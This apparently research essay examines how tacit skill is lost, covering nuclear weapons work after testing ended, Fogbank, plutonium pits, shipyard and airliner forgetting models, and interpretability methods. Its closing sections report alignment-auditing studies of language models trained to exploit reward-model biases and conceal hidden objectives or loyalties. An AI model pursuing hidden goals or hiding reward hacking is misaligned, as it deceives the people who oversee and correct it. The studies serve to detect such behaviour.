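Turkle's interviewees also worried about the codes. Older designers had each written a code from scratch at some point, while younger ones tended to modify somebody else's without understanding every part. A Los Alamos designer whom Turkle calls Adam Luft said he felt confident only when he could get into the underlying program and test one part against another.

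Luft distinguished between verifying a code and validating it. Verifying means checking that the computer has solved the equations correctly, which designers can do without a nuclear test. Validating means checking that the equations are the right ones, which is much harder. Old test data helps, but only for weapons and conditions similar to those already tested, and the stockpile becomes less like them as it ages.

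Opinions of simulation didn't divide neatly by age. Some young scientists at Los Alamos disliked the laboratory's virtual-reality displays and said they learned little from them. At Livermore, older scientists who had been hostile to simulation came to accept it after the laboratory began to compare weapons design to building bridges, since engineers don't test a bridge before they build it. The comparison isn't very reassuring. Engineers can trust their calculations partly because many bridges have stood up under traffic and a few have collapsed.

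Livermore's giant laser, the National Ignition Facility, offers something closer to a check. It is designed to compress tiny fuel capsules until they release more fusion energy than the laser put in, which physicists call ignition. The facility's director had predicted ignition by late 2012. According to a Department of Energy report that year, the shots were producing less energy than the simulation codes predicted. Livermore achieved ignition in December 2022, ten years later than the director had predicted.

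The laser's early failures show that well-funded experts with the best computers in the world can be confidently mistaken about physics closely related to that of weapons, and that an experiment short of a nuclear test can correct them. The failures don't mean that the weapons codes are wrong, since a fuel capsule is different from a bomb.

On his last visit to Livermore, Gusterson found designers very confident in the stockpile. They said their confidence came from the way the new experiments and the codes converged, and from how closely designers agreed with one another. The experiments are a good reason for confidence, but the agreement is a much weaker one, because designers would also agree if the whole laboratory were drifting in the same direction.

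### Saving what the old hands knew

The first years after the moratorium were the worst for the workforce. Between 1993 and 1996, Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers while more than 400 left. Staff whose work was most closely tied to the test site suffered most. Diagnostic physicists, who had built the instruments that recorded underground explosions, had been one of the most powerful groups in the laboratory. By 2000 the average age in their division was 49, and most members of one of its groups had retired within four years.

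The laboratories tried to record what these people knew. Los Alamos and Livermore set up archives in the early 1990s, and Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, filmed groups of experts talking about their old projects and indexed the recordings. When Seymour Sack, a celebrated Livermore designer, was about to retire in 2005, colleagues worried that he had left a lot of important things unwritten because his memory was so good. They began filming him and everyone else who was about to leave.

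McNamara spent a couple of hours watching a retired expert write notes on the data from a test in the 1980s. He explained that many things could affect the quality of the data, and that somebody who had never worked on a test might not know to allow for them. "This is all in my head," he told her.

She doubts that such archives preserve much knowledge. A memo written during preparations for a test made sense to the people preparing it. Once they have gone, she argues, the memo is only an object until somebody finds a new use for it. This seems too pessimistic about the man with the notes. He was recording the kind of detail that Collins calls relational knowledge, which is lost only if nobody thinks to mention it. A fair trial would be to give one young physicist the data with his notes and another the data alone, and see who makes fewer mistakes.

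Critics also accused the training programmes of getting round the test ban. In 1998 Sandia cancelled a flight test of a new guidance system after outsiders called it disguised weapons design. Its managers had described the test as practice for their engineers. The next year, a magazine article warned that a planned database of weapons knowledge would be the best target foreign spies had ever had, and nobody ever built the database. Anyone who tries to preserve a skill during a ban can expect similar suspicion, some of it justified.

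McNamara found that most of her colleagues cared more about the weapons they currently had to look after than about knowledge that might be needed later. In 1998, a commission set up by Congress criticised the Department of Energy for having no proper plan to replace its experts.

Buffett (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons*, thought little had improved. She concluded that Livermore did not do enough to have scientists of different generations work together, and that it lacked an adequate system for capturing what they knew. Hers is a student paper from the Air War College, and the archives and the commission contradict its claim that the government had not recognised the problem. Her comparison with nuclear power is more useful. Germany had decided to close its reactors and was short of students and expert regulators, but it still needed people who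 could keep the plants safe until the last one shut.

Still, nearly fifteen years after the last test, McNamara described the American weapons programmes as remarkably healthy. Many of the most experienced people had left, but nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the arsenal. This did not prove that the weapons were reliable, but the collapse some designers had predicted had not happened.

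### Knowledge that lies between specialists

In 2007, Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, argued that weapons knowledge is spread over many specialities rather than held mainly by designers. He said the specialists also need "transactional knowledge", the tacit knowledge that lets different groups work out technical decisions together.

Suppose a designer wants a part made more precisely than an engineer thinks is practical. Even if both are excellent at their own jobs, to reach a good decision the designer has to sense which of the engineer's objections are serious, and the engineer has to sense which of the designer's demands are negotiable. They can learn this only by bargaining with each other over real parts.

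Sims concluded that weapons knowledge is more vulnerable than MacKenzie and Spinardi thought, because a laboratory could keep all its designers and still lose a group they depend on, or lose the habit of working with that group. But Sims also concluded that it is less vulnerable in another way, because people create new knowledge whenever they take on new work, so the stock of skill that existed in 1992 was never going to simply shrink.

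One of his cases is the bargaining between designers and engineers. The two groups had fallen out of practice at it and had to relearn it when new work brought them together again. This supports both of his conclusions, since the skill faded and they recovered it without anyone to teach them. They could recover it because both groups still existed and had a reason to talk.

His other case is stockpile surveillance, the regular inspection of weapons for defects and signs of ageing. It grew from a job for one or two engineers into one for a group of about fifteen. Inspection became a large part of the laboratory's work, and far more people had experience of it than in the days of testing. The larger group wasn't necessarily more skilled, though, and being good at inspection would not have enabled its members to design a new weapon or run a test.

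Whether weapons knowledge declined after 1992 therefore depends partly on what the knowledge is for. The ability to carry out an underground test clearly declined, as the ages of the diagnostic physicists suggest, but the ability to look after old weapons may well have grown. A disarmament campaigner and a laboratory director could look at the same facts and disagree about whether anything important had been lost.

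Sims conceded that closing the weapons complex completely would bring about uninvention within a generation or two, almost the same estimate as MacKenzie and Spinardi's. He did disagree with them about what a test ban does.

### Fogbank

The best-known case of forgetting in the American weapons programme concerns manufacturing rather than design. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. Workers at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it in the 1980s. Production then stopped, and the government later dismantled the facilities, except for a small pilot plant. In 2000, officials planning to refurbish the W76 realised that they would need more Fogbank and that making it again would be one of the project's biggest risks.

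The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, described what went wrong in a March 2009 report on refurbishing nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons complex, had kept few records of how workers made the material in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left.

The agency had anticipated the problem. It planned to build a new factory early enough to leave time to relearn the process, to practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and to develop a substitute that was easier to make. According to the GAO, it carried out none of these plans properly. The problems with Fogbank added $69 million to the cost of the refurbishment and delayed it by at least a year.

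The GAO's account of Fogbank points to poor records and bad management at least as much as to lost tacit knowledge, though people often cite the case as proof that such knowledge can vanish. Later in 2009, an article in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* gave a third explanation. Engineers had reconstructed the old process and followed it in the new factory, but the product was not good enough. They eventually found that the original process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, though the workers of the 1980s had never known it mattered. Modern cleaning methods had removed the impurity.

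If that is right, better records might not have helped, because nobody knew that Fogbank depended on an impurity. An apprenticeship wouldn't have passed this on either, since the old workers succeeded because their material was slightly impure, not because they had a special skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi's point that a replacement material is never exactly equivalent fits this case better than their point about skill.

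The break in production made the fault harder to trace. If the plant had kept running, somebody would have introduced the cleaner ingredient into a process that worked, seen the next batch go wrong and immediately suspected the ingredient. The engineers who restarted the plant had a new building, new staff and new supplies all at once, so the fault could have been almost anywhere. The loss of skill probably did most harm here, because experienced workers could have ruled out some of the possibilities.

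Fogbank is therefore good evidence that surviving documents may not be enough to reproduce a process, though the case for the missing part being tacit is rather weak. It also shows that the loss can be limited, since the engineers recovered the process in years rather than decades. They had a working pilot plant, old warheads that still contained the original material, and plenty of money. People starting after two generations without weapons work might have none of these advantages.

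This is also a problem for Kidder's hope that making identical copies would remove the need to trust designers' judgement. Somebody still had to decide whether the new Fogbank was close enough to the old, without a nuclear test to check.

### Making plutonium cores again

The government has had much more trouble restarting production of pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made more than a thousand a year in busy periods. Production stopped in 1989, after the FBI raided the plant to investigate environmental crimes, and never resumed there.

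In the mid-1990s the Department of Energy gave Los Alamos the job of making plutonium pits. The laboratory made its first pit to the required standard in 2003, but took until 2007 to produce one that it could certify for the stockpile. It went on to make about thirty, never more than eleven in a year, before stopping in the early 2010s. In 2013 the laboratory paused most work in its plutonium building because of safety problems. So it had to start again, and in October 2024 the NNSA announced that Los Alamos had completed the first stockpile-quality pit for a new warhead, the W87-1.

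Making one acceptable pit is still far short of regular production. The law requires the NNSA to make at least 80 pits a year by 2030, and the agency has told Congress that it will miss that date. It plans to make 30 a year at Los Alamos and 50 at a new factory in South Carolina, which it does not expect to finish until the 2030s. In 2023 the GAO found that the NNSA still had no complete schedule or cost estimate.

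The problems continued through 2025. In January, the government settled a lawsuit by agreeing to carry out a new environmental review of the whole plan. In August, the Department of Energy ordered a special study of the programme's leadership and management. By the start of 2026, Los Alamos had shown that it could again make a pit good enough for the stockpile, but nobody had shown that they could make pits at the rate the law requires.

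Los Alamos produced its first certified pit eighteen years after production ended at Rocky Flats. Most of that time probably wasn't needed to relearn a lost craft. Los Alamos had made small numbers of pits for nuclear tests until 1992, so some of its staff knew how to work plutonium. They lacked a factory, approved procedures and experience of making the same pit repeatedly. The government was also in no hurry for several years after the Cold War.

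The end of testing also made the job harder. An earlier generation could have put one of the new pits in a weapon and exploded it in Nevada. Scientists at Los Alamos instead spent years using simulations, smaller experiments and comparisons with pits from Rocky Flats to convince themselves that the differences between the two plants' products didn't matter.

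## How fast skill is lost when it is not used

MacKenzie and Spinardi's "two generations" is roughly how long it takes for everyone who has done a job to die. Factories may lose experience much faster. One group of economists estimated that wartime shipyards lost a quarter of their know-how every month, but another economist later studied the same shipyards and found that they may have lost none.

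An organisation can lose skill because its workers get out of practice, because experienced workers leave, or because it stops training newcomers. Most measurements don't separate the first two causes, and hardly any cover a period when an organisation trained nobody. The distinction matters because some losses are easier to reverse than others. Workers who are out of practice can practise again, and an employer can sometimes rehire people who have left. When training stops, the problem may go unnoticed for years because experienced workers are still doing the work, but eventually nobody remains who can teach the skill.

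### How quickly people get out of practice

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, a 1998 paper by the psychologist Winfred Arthur and three colleagues, combined the results of dozens of experiments. People who had not used a skill for more than a year performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse than they had at the end of their training. The average trainee would then rank below roughly nine in ten people who had just finished training. Performance declined more on mental tasks and tasks that demanded accuracy than on physical ones.

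Most of these people had learned the skill only recently, so someone with twenty years of experience would probably lose less than the figure suggests. In 1984 the psychologist Harry Bahrick published a study of 733 people who were learning Spanish or had studied it up to fifty years earlier. They forgot a good deal in the first three to six years and then very little for about the next twenty-five. Those who had learned more kept more.

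School Spanish is mostly explicit knowledge, and a weapons designer's tacit judgement may not last as well. Still, Bahrick's result makes it plausible that retired experts could be useful teachers long after they stopped work.

### The standard model of organisational forgetting

Economists usually treat an organisation's experience as a stock that grows as it makes things and shrinks as it forgets:

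K(t) = λK(t − 1) + q(t − 1)

K(t) is the stock of experience at the start of month t, and q(t − 1) is the number of units the organisation made in the previous month. λ (lambda) is the share of the stock that the organisation keeps from one month to the next. If λ is 1, the organisation forgets nothing, and K is the total number of units it has made. If λ is 0.95, the organisation loses 5% of its experience each month.

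A second equation connects experience to the work needed to make each unit:

labour per unit = A × K^(−b)

A is a constant, and b measures how quickly people learn. Every time K doubles, labour per unit falls by the same proportion. For example, if each doubling cuts labour by 20%, b is about 0.32.

If a factory with this learning curve and a λ of 0.95 closes for a year, it keeps 0.95¹², or 54%, of its experience. Raising 0.54 to the power −0.32 gives 1.22, so each unit will take about 22% more labour when the factory reopens. After a five-year closure, it will have less than 5% of its experience, and each unit will take about 2.7 times as much labour as before the closure.

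The loss can't go on at this rate for ever, because at some point the factory is back where it began. If its experience was equivalent to 1,000 units when it closed, it would fall to the equivalent of one unit after a little over eleven years. Each unit would then take about nine times as much labour as before the closure, but the factory could still make it, as it did the first time. The model describes how much more labour production takes, and has no point at which production becomes impossible.

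The model also leaves out why skill is lost. In it, a factory loses the same share of its experience every month whether its staff are out of practice or have died, which is hard to reconcile with Bahrick's finding that his subjects stopped forgetting. The factory must also make as many units to rebuild its experience as it did to acquire it. People usually relearn faster than they learn, as Hermann Ebbinghaus found in the 1880s when he memorised lists of syllables, forgot them and memorised them again. If the same is true of factories, they may recover sooner than the model predicts.

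### How much did the Liberty shipbuilders forget?

The best-known estimate comes from Liberty ships, the cargo ships that American yards built by the thousand during the Second World War. Many yards built the same fairly standard design at once, and the time to build a ship fell from around eight months for the first ones to an average of under two months by 1943.

In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple used monthly data from thirteen yards and estimated λ at about 0.75. At that rate, a yard that stopped work for a year would keep only about 3% of its experience. They also found that yards that started later began at a higher level of productivity, so they had evidently learned something from the others. Once a yard was running, though, it no longer seemed to benefit from what other yards learned.

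Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used records from the US National Archives and found much lower rates of forgetting, which he wrote "may well be zero". A blog post, *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, quotes the economist César Hidalgo as putting Thompson's estimate at 3% to 6% a month. Hidalgo adds that a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right at 6%, but at 3% it would take nearly two years.

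One reason for the disagreement is that Thompson could account for what else the yards were building. If a yard moves its best crews to a new type of ship, its remaining Liberty ships will take more labour even though nobody has forgotten anything. A model that leaves out the new ships may therefore overestimate how much skill was lost.

Estimates of forgetting also depend on the assumed shape of the learning curve. Suppose a yard launches the same number of ships every month. In the standard model, its experience stops growing once it forgets as much each month as it learns, and labour per ship levels off. This happens when experience equals four months' output if λ is 0.75, and twenty months' output if λ is 0.95. But labour per ship would also level off if the yard had run out of ways to improve. An economist who assumes that there is always more to learn will then find forgetting even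 if the yard has forgotten nothing. Thompson's richer data allowed him to try other shapes for the curve.

Both estimates come from ups and downs in production at yards that were busy for most of the war, not from a yard that stood idle for a year and then restarted. Anything they imply about a long closure is therefore an extrapolation.

Argote, Beckman and Epple found no clear evidence that labour turnover helped explain the forgetting, even though wartime yards were constantly losing and hiring workers. Perhaps much of the yards' knowledge was in their layout, equipment and routines, which stay when a welder leaves. If so, a yard could keep much of its knowledge despite high turnover, but it would lose its routines if it closed, because routines exist only while people follow them.

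### The Lockheed TriStar

Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner, is closer to a case of interrupted production. Lockheed delivered about forty a year in 1973 and 1974, but orders collapsed, and by 1978 it was delivering fewer than ten a year. Demand then recovered for a few years. The later aircraft took more labour to build than some of the earlier ones, whereas the labour needed should have kept falling if experience never faded.

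In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), the economist Lanier Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 4% of its experience a month, or 39% a year. He suggested that layoffs were partly responsible. Union rules let senior workers keep a job by moving into someone else's, so production cuts removed some workers and left others doing unfamiliar work. Lockheed had also introduced a shorter version of the aircraft, which Benkard accounted for by estimating how much experience carried over between the two versions.

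Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski offered a simpler explanation, arguing that earlier researchers had left out ordinary disruptions such as strikes and parts shortages (Clement 2011, *Is forgetting a problem?*). The manufacturer also sometimes took a part from an unfinished aircraft when an airline urgently needed a replacement, and the unfinished aircraft then had to wait for another.

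Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked as economists at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s, so they knew in detail how its MD-80 airliner was made. When they and Kleiner included these disruptions in a model of MD-80 production, it closely followed actual costs, even when costs rose as output increased, so they did not need forgetting to explain the rise. They had no data on parts shortages at Lockheed and used a substitute measure, but forgetting seemed much less important there too.

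They also found that costs at the two companies rose slightly just before and just after strikes, then soon returned to normal. Forgetting during a strike can't explain an increase before it, so at least some of the extra cost must have come from disruption. Clement describes the small increase afterwards as consistent with individual workers getting rusty.

However, supervisors and managers kept building aircraft during the strikes, and the strikers came back. The comparison shows that a company can lose most of its shop-floor workers for a while without much lasting harm, but not what would happen if the supervisors left too or if new workers permanently replaced the strikers.

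The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters. Every row uses the same illustrative learning curve, in which labour falls 20% each time experience doubles.

| Experience lost each month | Estimate | Experience left after one year | Labour per unit after one year | Labour per unit after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Argote, Beckman and Epple | 3% | 3.0 times | As if starting afresh |
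| 6% | Thompson, upper figure | 48% | 1.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 4% | Benkard | 61% | 1.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 3% | Thompson, lower figure | 69% | 1.1 times | 1.8 times |
| 0% | Thompson, if there was no forgetting | 100% | No change | No change |

All but the highest estimate imply that a one-year closure would cause a modest setback. The estimates differ much more for a five-year closure. They are also least reliable at that length, because nobody in these studies stopped for nearly that long.

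### Britain's Astute submarines

A more recent case involves a longer gap and a product that is harder to build. The shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness, in north-west England, designed the Vanguard class of nuclear submarines in the 1980s, but Britain did not order its next class, the Astute, until 1997. In between, the Cold War ended and the yard cut its workforce from about 14,500 in 1990 to under 6,000 in 1995.

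The yard had only a short gap in building submarines, between finishing the last Vanguard boat in 1999 and laying down the first Astute in 2001. The designers had a much longer gap. By late 2009, the first three Astute boats were officially estimated to be 57 months late and £1.35 billion (53%) over budget.

John Schank and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, found in a 2011 volume of *Learning from Experience* that the yard no longer had enough experienced submarine designers and engineers. In 2003 it brought in Electric Boat, the American submarine builder, which sent experienced staff to Barrow and did some of the design work in the United States. The programme then began to improve. The yard had needed people who were still designing submarines, so its problem was not only a lack of money or time.

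Some of the delay came from waiting for parts rather than from lost skill at Barrow. Firms that make specialised submarine parts can't go for years without orders, so some had turned to other work, and the yard had to find replacements or help the old suppliers start again.

Management caused a lot of trouble too. Under a contract that assumed large savings, the Ministry of Defence had handed much of its responsibility for the design to the main contractor, which had never designed a submarine. The designers were using new three-dimensional design software, and the yard began construction before they had finished the drawings. Even an experienced workforce would have struggled under these conditions.

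Bad management is hard to separate from lost skill, because running a submarine programme is itself a skill, and Britain had let it fade along with the skills of the designers. The ministry had also cut its own technical staff, and officials who had overseen the Vanguard class might have recognised that the new contract was unrealistic.

Nobody has worked out how many of the 57 months each cause accounts for. The fourth boat, *Audacious*, was also late, entering service only in 2021. By then Barrow had been building Astutes for twenty years, so a gap in the 1990s is a poor explanation for that delay. Forgetting probably made the early problems worse, but the evidence doesn't support attributing the whole overrun to it. The recovery also depended on Electric Boat, a foreign yard that had kept working, just as Fogbank's engineers depended on a surviving pilot plant. Help from such a yard would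 not be available after a worldwide hiatus.

### Can a skill die out while people still practise it?

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that a skill can disappear even if people never stop practising it, if too few people do so. He set out a mathematical model of this in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004).

In the model, every learner in a group of N people tries to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than the person they copy, but a few do better, through luck or a useful mistake. The next generation then copies the best learner. A large group is more likely to include someone who does better, so it can keep or improve a skill that a small group would slowly lose.

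The average change in skill from one generation to the next is:

change = −α + β(ln N + 0.577)

Here α measures how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β measures how much the copies vary. Skill grows if the group is larger than a critical size of e^(α/β − 0.577), and shrinks if it is smaller. The critical size is about 31 people for an easy skill with an α/β of 4, and about 1,700 for a hard one with an α/β of 8.

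Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians had a much simpler set of tools than Aboriginal Australians on the mainland. Rising seas cut Tasmania off more than 10,000 years ago, and its population was probably about 4,000 when Europeans arrived. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians once made bone tools and ate fish, but had largely stopped doing both by about 3,500 years ago. Henrich argued that the population had become too small to maintain its more difficult skills.

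Dwight Read, another anthropologist, replied in 2006 that Tasmanians may have had good reasons to give up these things. In his view, the complexity of a society's tools depends mainly on its environment and how it gets food, not on its population. Someone who can get enough food from seals and shellfish may not want to spend time fishing. If so, the apparent loss of skill was closer to abandonment. Read also questioned whether people really learn by trying to copy the single best practitioner.

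Krist Vaesen and colleagues went further in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), arguing that the models depend on unrealistic assumptions and that neither archaeology nor studies of living societies support them well.

Some evidence supports Henrich. In a 2010 study, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten societies in Oceania and found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complicated ones. In a 2013 experiment, Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of two to sixteen people learn to draw an arrowhead and a fishing net on a computer. The larger groups were better at preserving the more complex design. But ten societies is a small sample, and a short computer game played by students is very different from a population losing a craft over centuries.

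Henrich's model can't show that the fifty to eighty American weapons designers of the Cold War were too few to sustain their craft, because the critical population size is very sensitive to α/β, which nobody has measured for weapons design. Raising the ratio from 7 to 8 raises the critical size from about 600 to about 1,700. Designers also had textbooks, physical theory and test results, so they could correct mistakes that a learner who only watches an expert would copy. If Henrich is right about Tasmania, the loss of skill there took thousands of years.

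### From production to research

Nobody has a reliable λ for research. Researchers get rusty, resign and retire like other workers, but a rate of forgetting measured in a shipyard can't be applied directly to a laboratory. A shipyard makes nearly the same thing again and again, so an economist can track its skill by comparing the hours that went into the fiftieth ship and the hundredth. Two research projects may have so little in common that an economist could learn almost nothing about skill by comparing their hours.

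Researchers may also lose experience that was no longer worth having. If a better instrument replaces an old one, it hardly matters that people forget how to keep the old one working. A fast-moving field can therefore lose a lot of skill each year and still improve, provided that its members keep learning. During a hiatus, they would continue to forget old skills without learning new ones.

Departures probably do more damage in research, because a method may depend on very few people. Suppose each expert independently has a one in ten chance of leaving in any year. If only one person knows a technique, the laboratory has a 65% chance of losing it within ten years. If five people know it, the chance is about 12%, and if fifty do, it is negligible. Real departures are often linked, since a closure or a funding cut can remove all fifty people at once. Still, a research group can probably protect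 itself with fairly little effort by having several people learn each technique before anybody leaves.

A gap in training can also be more serious in research than in shipbuilding. A shipyard can teach a beginner to weld within months, but a field with apprenticeships as long as those in weapons design has to restart training years before its last experts are gone.

A shipyard can also tell when it is out of practice, because each ship takes longer to build. A research group may get no such warning, because it can publish as much as before while choosing worse questions. Weapons designers reportedly had no warning either during the test pause of 1958 to 1961. A research group's skill can decline even without a pause, for example if researchers let AI systems do most of the work.

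## Interpretability: how much of the work is craft

AI alignment research has no measurements like those from the shipyards, so finding out how much of it is tacit requires looking at how researchers do it. Interpretability is a good place to start because its researchers publish unusually detailed accounts of their methods, including the steps they did by hand.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic give one of the fullest accounts in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Their method traces the steps by which a language model arrives at a particular word. One of their examples is how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, adds 36 and 59. The model learned to add during training, without anyone programming it to, so the researchers had to look inside it to find out how it produces 95.

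### From a question to a graph

The first step is to choose a behaviour to study. Ameisen and colleagues mostly chose cases that avoid a known limitation of their method, which does not explain attention, the part of a language model that moves information from one word to another. The limitation appeared when they gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The method traced the model's answer, "B", to a feature that responds to the correct option, but did not show how the model had identified that option as correct.

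A newcomer can read about this blind spot, but predicting which untried examples will turn out well is harder to learn from a paper. Anthropic's researchers have estimated that the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they decide themselves what counts as satisfying.

The next step is to find the parts of the model that matter. Its basic units, neurons, often respond to a mixture of unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to redescribe the model's activity in terms of "features", each of which ideally stands for one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. The best-known kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which describes the activity at one point in the model using a few features at a time from a very long list.

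Ameisen and colleagues used a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates what some of the model's components compute. Their largest for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on average for each token (a word or piece of a word).

Most of this step is published. The paper gives the equations, many of the settings and estimates of the computing time, such as about 210 hours on one high-end chip for a small open model. The researchers initially relied on judgement for some of the settings. They aimed for no more than a few hundred active features because their early trials suggested that this produced graphs they could interpret. Anyone can now copy that number without repeating the trials.

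The transcoder imitates the original components imperfectly. When the researchers substituted it for those components in a smaller model, the most likely next token stayed the same for only about half of their test prompts. When they study a particular prompt, they add a correction that makes the output match the original model's exactly, but the correction appears in the results as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.

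Software then draws an "attribution graph", a diagram of how the active features affect one another and the answer. Each arrow has a weight:

influence of s on t = activity of s × strength of the connection from s to t

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the software removes the features and arrows that contribute least to the answer. By default it keeps the features responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose their thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. For one prompt, the default left 55 points in the graph, while a looser setting left 236. Choosing a threshold requires a judgment about how much detail a reader can handle, but that choice is also published.

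### Naming the features

The graph shows that one feature influences another, but not what either means. To name a feature, the researchers look at passages of text that activate it, the words it makes more likely and the features it connects to. They sometimes started from labels written by an automated system, but generally found human labels more reliable, a judgment based on their experience rather than a controlled comparison.

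Arithmetic gave the researchers a rare chance to check their labels. There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers between 0 and 99, so they could plot exactly which sums activated each feature. They had made "numerous mistakes" when they relied on ordinary passages of text. For example, they thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it responded only to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

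The experts' judgment of features was less reliable than it might have seemed, and they could correct it with a plot that anybody can learn to make. In this case, the skill of naming features seems possible to write down. But there is no equivalent plot for features related to refusing harmful requests, because nobody can list every request that a model might refuse. Ameisen and colleagues expect mistakes to be much worse for those features.

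The researchers also had to decide which features belong together. One prompt asked the model to complete the acronym of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group. Three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. The researchers treated the three as one because only the word's first letter, D, mattered for this prompt, though the differences might be important for another.

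The researchers tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method could produce all the groupings they needed. They did not measure how good their own groupings were, and left readers to judge whether the groupings made sense. Of all the steps in the paper, this one most clearly depends on judgement, and a researcher who wants a tidy story could easily produce one here without meaning to.

### Testing the explanation

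According to the graph, Haiku works out the approximate size of the sum and its last digit along separate paths, then combines them. The researchers tested this by setting selected features to the opposite of their normal values. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95. It kept the approximate size but gave the last digit of 9 + 9.

By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. The output was 91. The two paths seem to be separate, but the neat explanation fit the first result partly by luck, and Ameisen and colleagues warn readers not to take it too literally.

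Anybody can see whether the model's answer changed, just as anybody could see whether a TEA laser worked, but it is harder to tell whether the explanation is right. The researchers usually changed several features at once and reported the range of layers (the model's successive stages of processing) where the change had the most effect. Across many pairs of features, the influence predicted by the graph correlated with the measured effect at 0.72. The predictions were reasonably good for the next layer or so and much worse many layers later. A successful test therefore supports the broad outline of an explanation more than its details.

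### A method that supplies its own labels

A more recent method removes much of the work of naming features. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the "Jacobian lens", or J-lens, which translates a model's internal activity into a ranked list of words. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

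Here h(ℓ, t) is the model's state, a list of numbers, at layer ℓ and position t in the text. The derivative measures how a small change to that state would alter the model's final state at the same or a later position, t′. The researchers average it over positions and a thousand prompts. They then multiply the model's state by J(ℓ) and apply the model's last step, which turns the result into scores for tokens. The highest-scoring tokens are those the state generally makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

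In one test, the model had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the J-lens list, though neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers replaced the internal direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. It worked less often, in 76 of 192 trials (40%), in a test that swapped the subject of many different questions, such as one country for another. Most failures were cases where the original idea was only weakly present in the list.

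The formula provides the label "spider", so nobody has to invent it, but a person still has to make sense of the list. The J-lens can name only ideas that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" (hidden instructions that hijack a model) appears as two words that the reader has to put together. In roughly the first third of the model's layers, the lists are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues also could not interpret some lists elsewhere, and they don't know whether those lists are noise or contain something they failed to recognise. They did not measure how often this happened.

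### A blind search for a hidden objective

In these studies, researchers chose what to explain. An audit is harder because the researchers don't know what they are looking for or whether there is anything to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested auditing with a game. They trained a model to believe that reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, have certain biases, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. They also trained the model to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

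Four teams that did not know the objective had three days to find it. Three had the model itself and its training data, and all three succeeded. Between them they used SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth could only talk to the model and failed.

The result shows that skilled people can find a hidden objective when they have enough access, but it gives little evidence of how much their skill mattered. The fourth team may have failed because it had less access. The training data also included documents describing the biases, so a team that searched in the right place could read most of the answer. To measure the value of experience, Marks and colleagues would have needed a team of beginners with the same access as the three teams that succeeded.

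The J-lens seems to make the search easier. When Gurnee and colleagues applied it to the same model, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even on unrelated prompts, such as a question about multiplication. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. But the researchers already knew the hidden objective and were counting those two words. An auditor who didn't know it would see them among ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant", and would have to notice that they were odd.

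### Giving the audit to AI agents

Human auditors can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh any number of times. An agent is a language model that can use tools and work through a long task. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, also from 2025, describes one that could talk to the target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to its first idea, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

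The agent worked from what language models learn from text and from the tools and instructions its developers gave it, without an apprenticeship to an experienced auditor. Even a 13% success rate therefore suggests that people can codify a good part of the skill.

However, the success rate may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic used the same game to develop the agent and to test it. The researchers took steps to avoid tailoring the agent to the game, but people who knew the answer built and adjusted it, so some of their judgement may have gone into its design.

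Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They made 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties or opposition to AI regulation, and trained the models not to admit to them. They then ran an auditing agent 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools. The agent succeeded if any of up to ten guesses was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded about 37% of the time.

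The best tools raised this to more than 50%. They used a second language model to write a wide variety of prompts, so the agent no longer had to generate them itself. The researchers thus automated part of knowing what to try, which an experienced auditor might call intuition.

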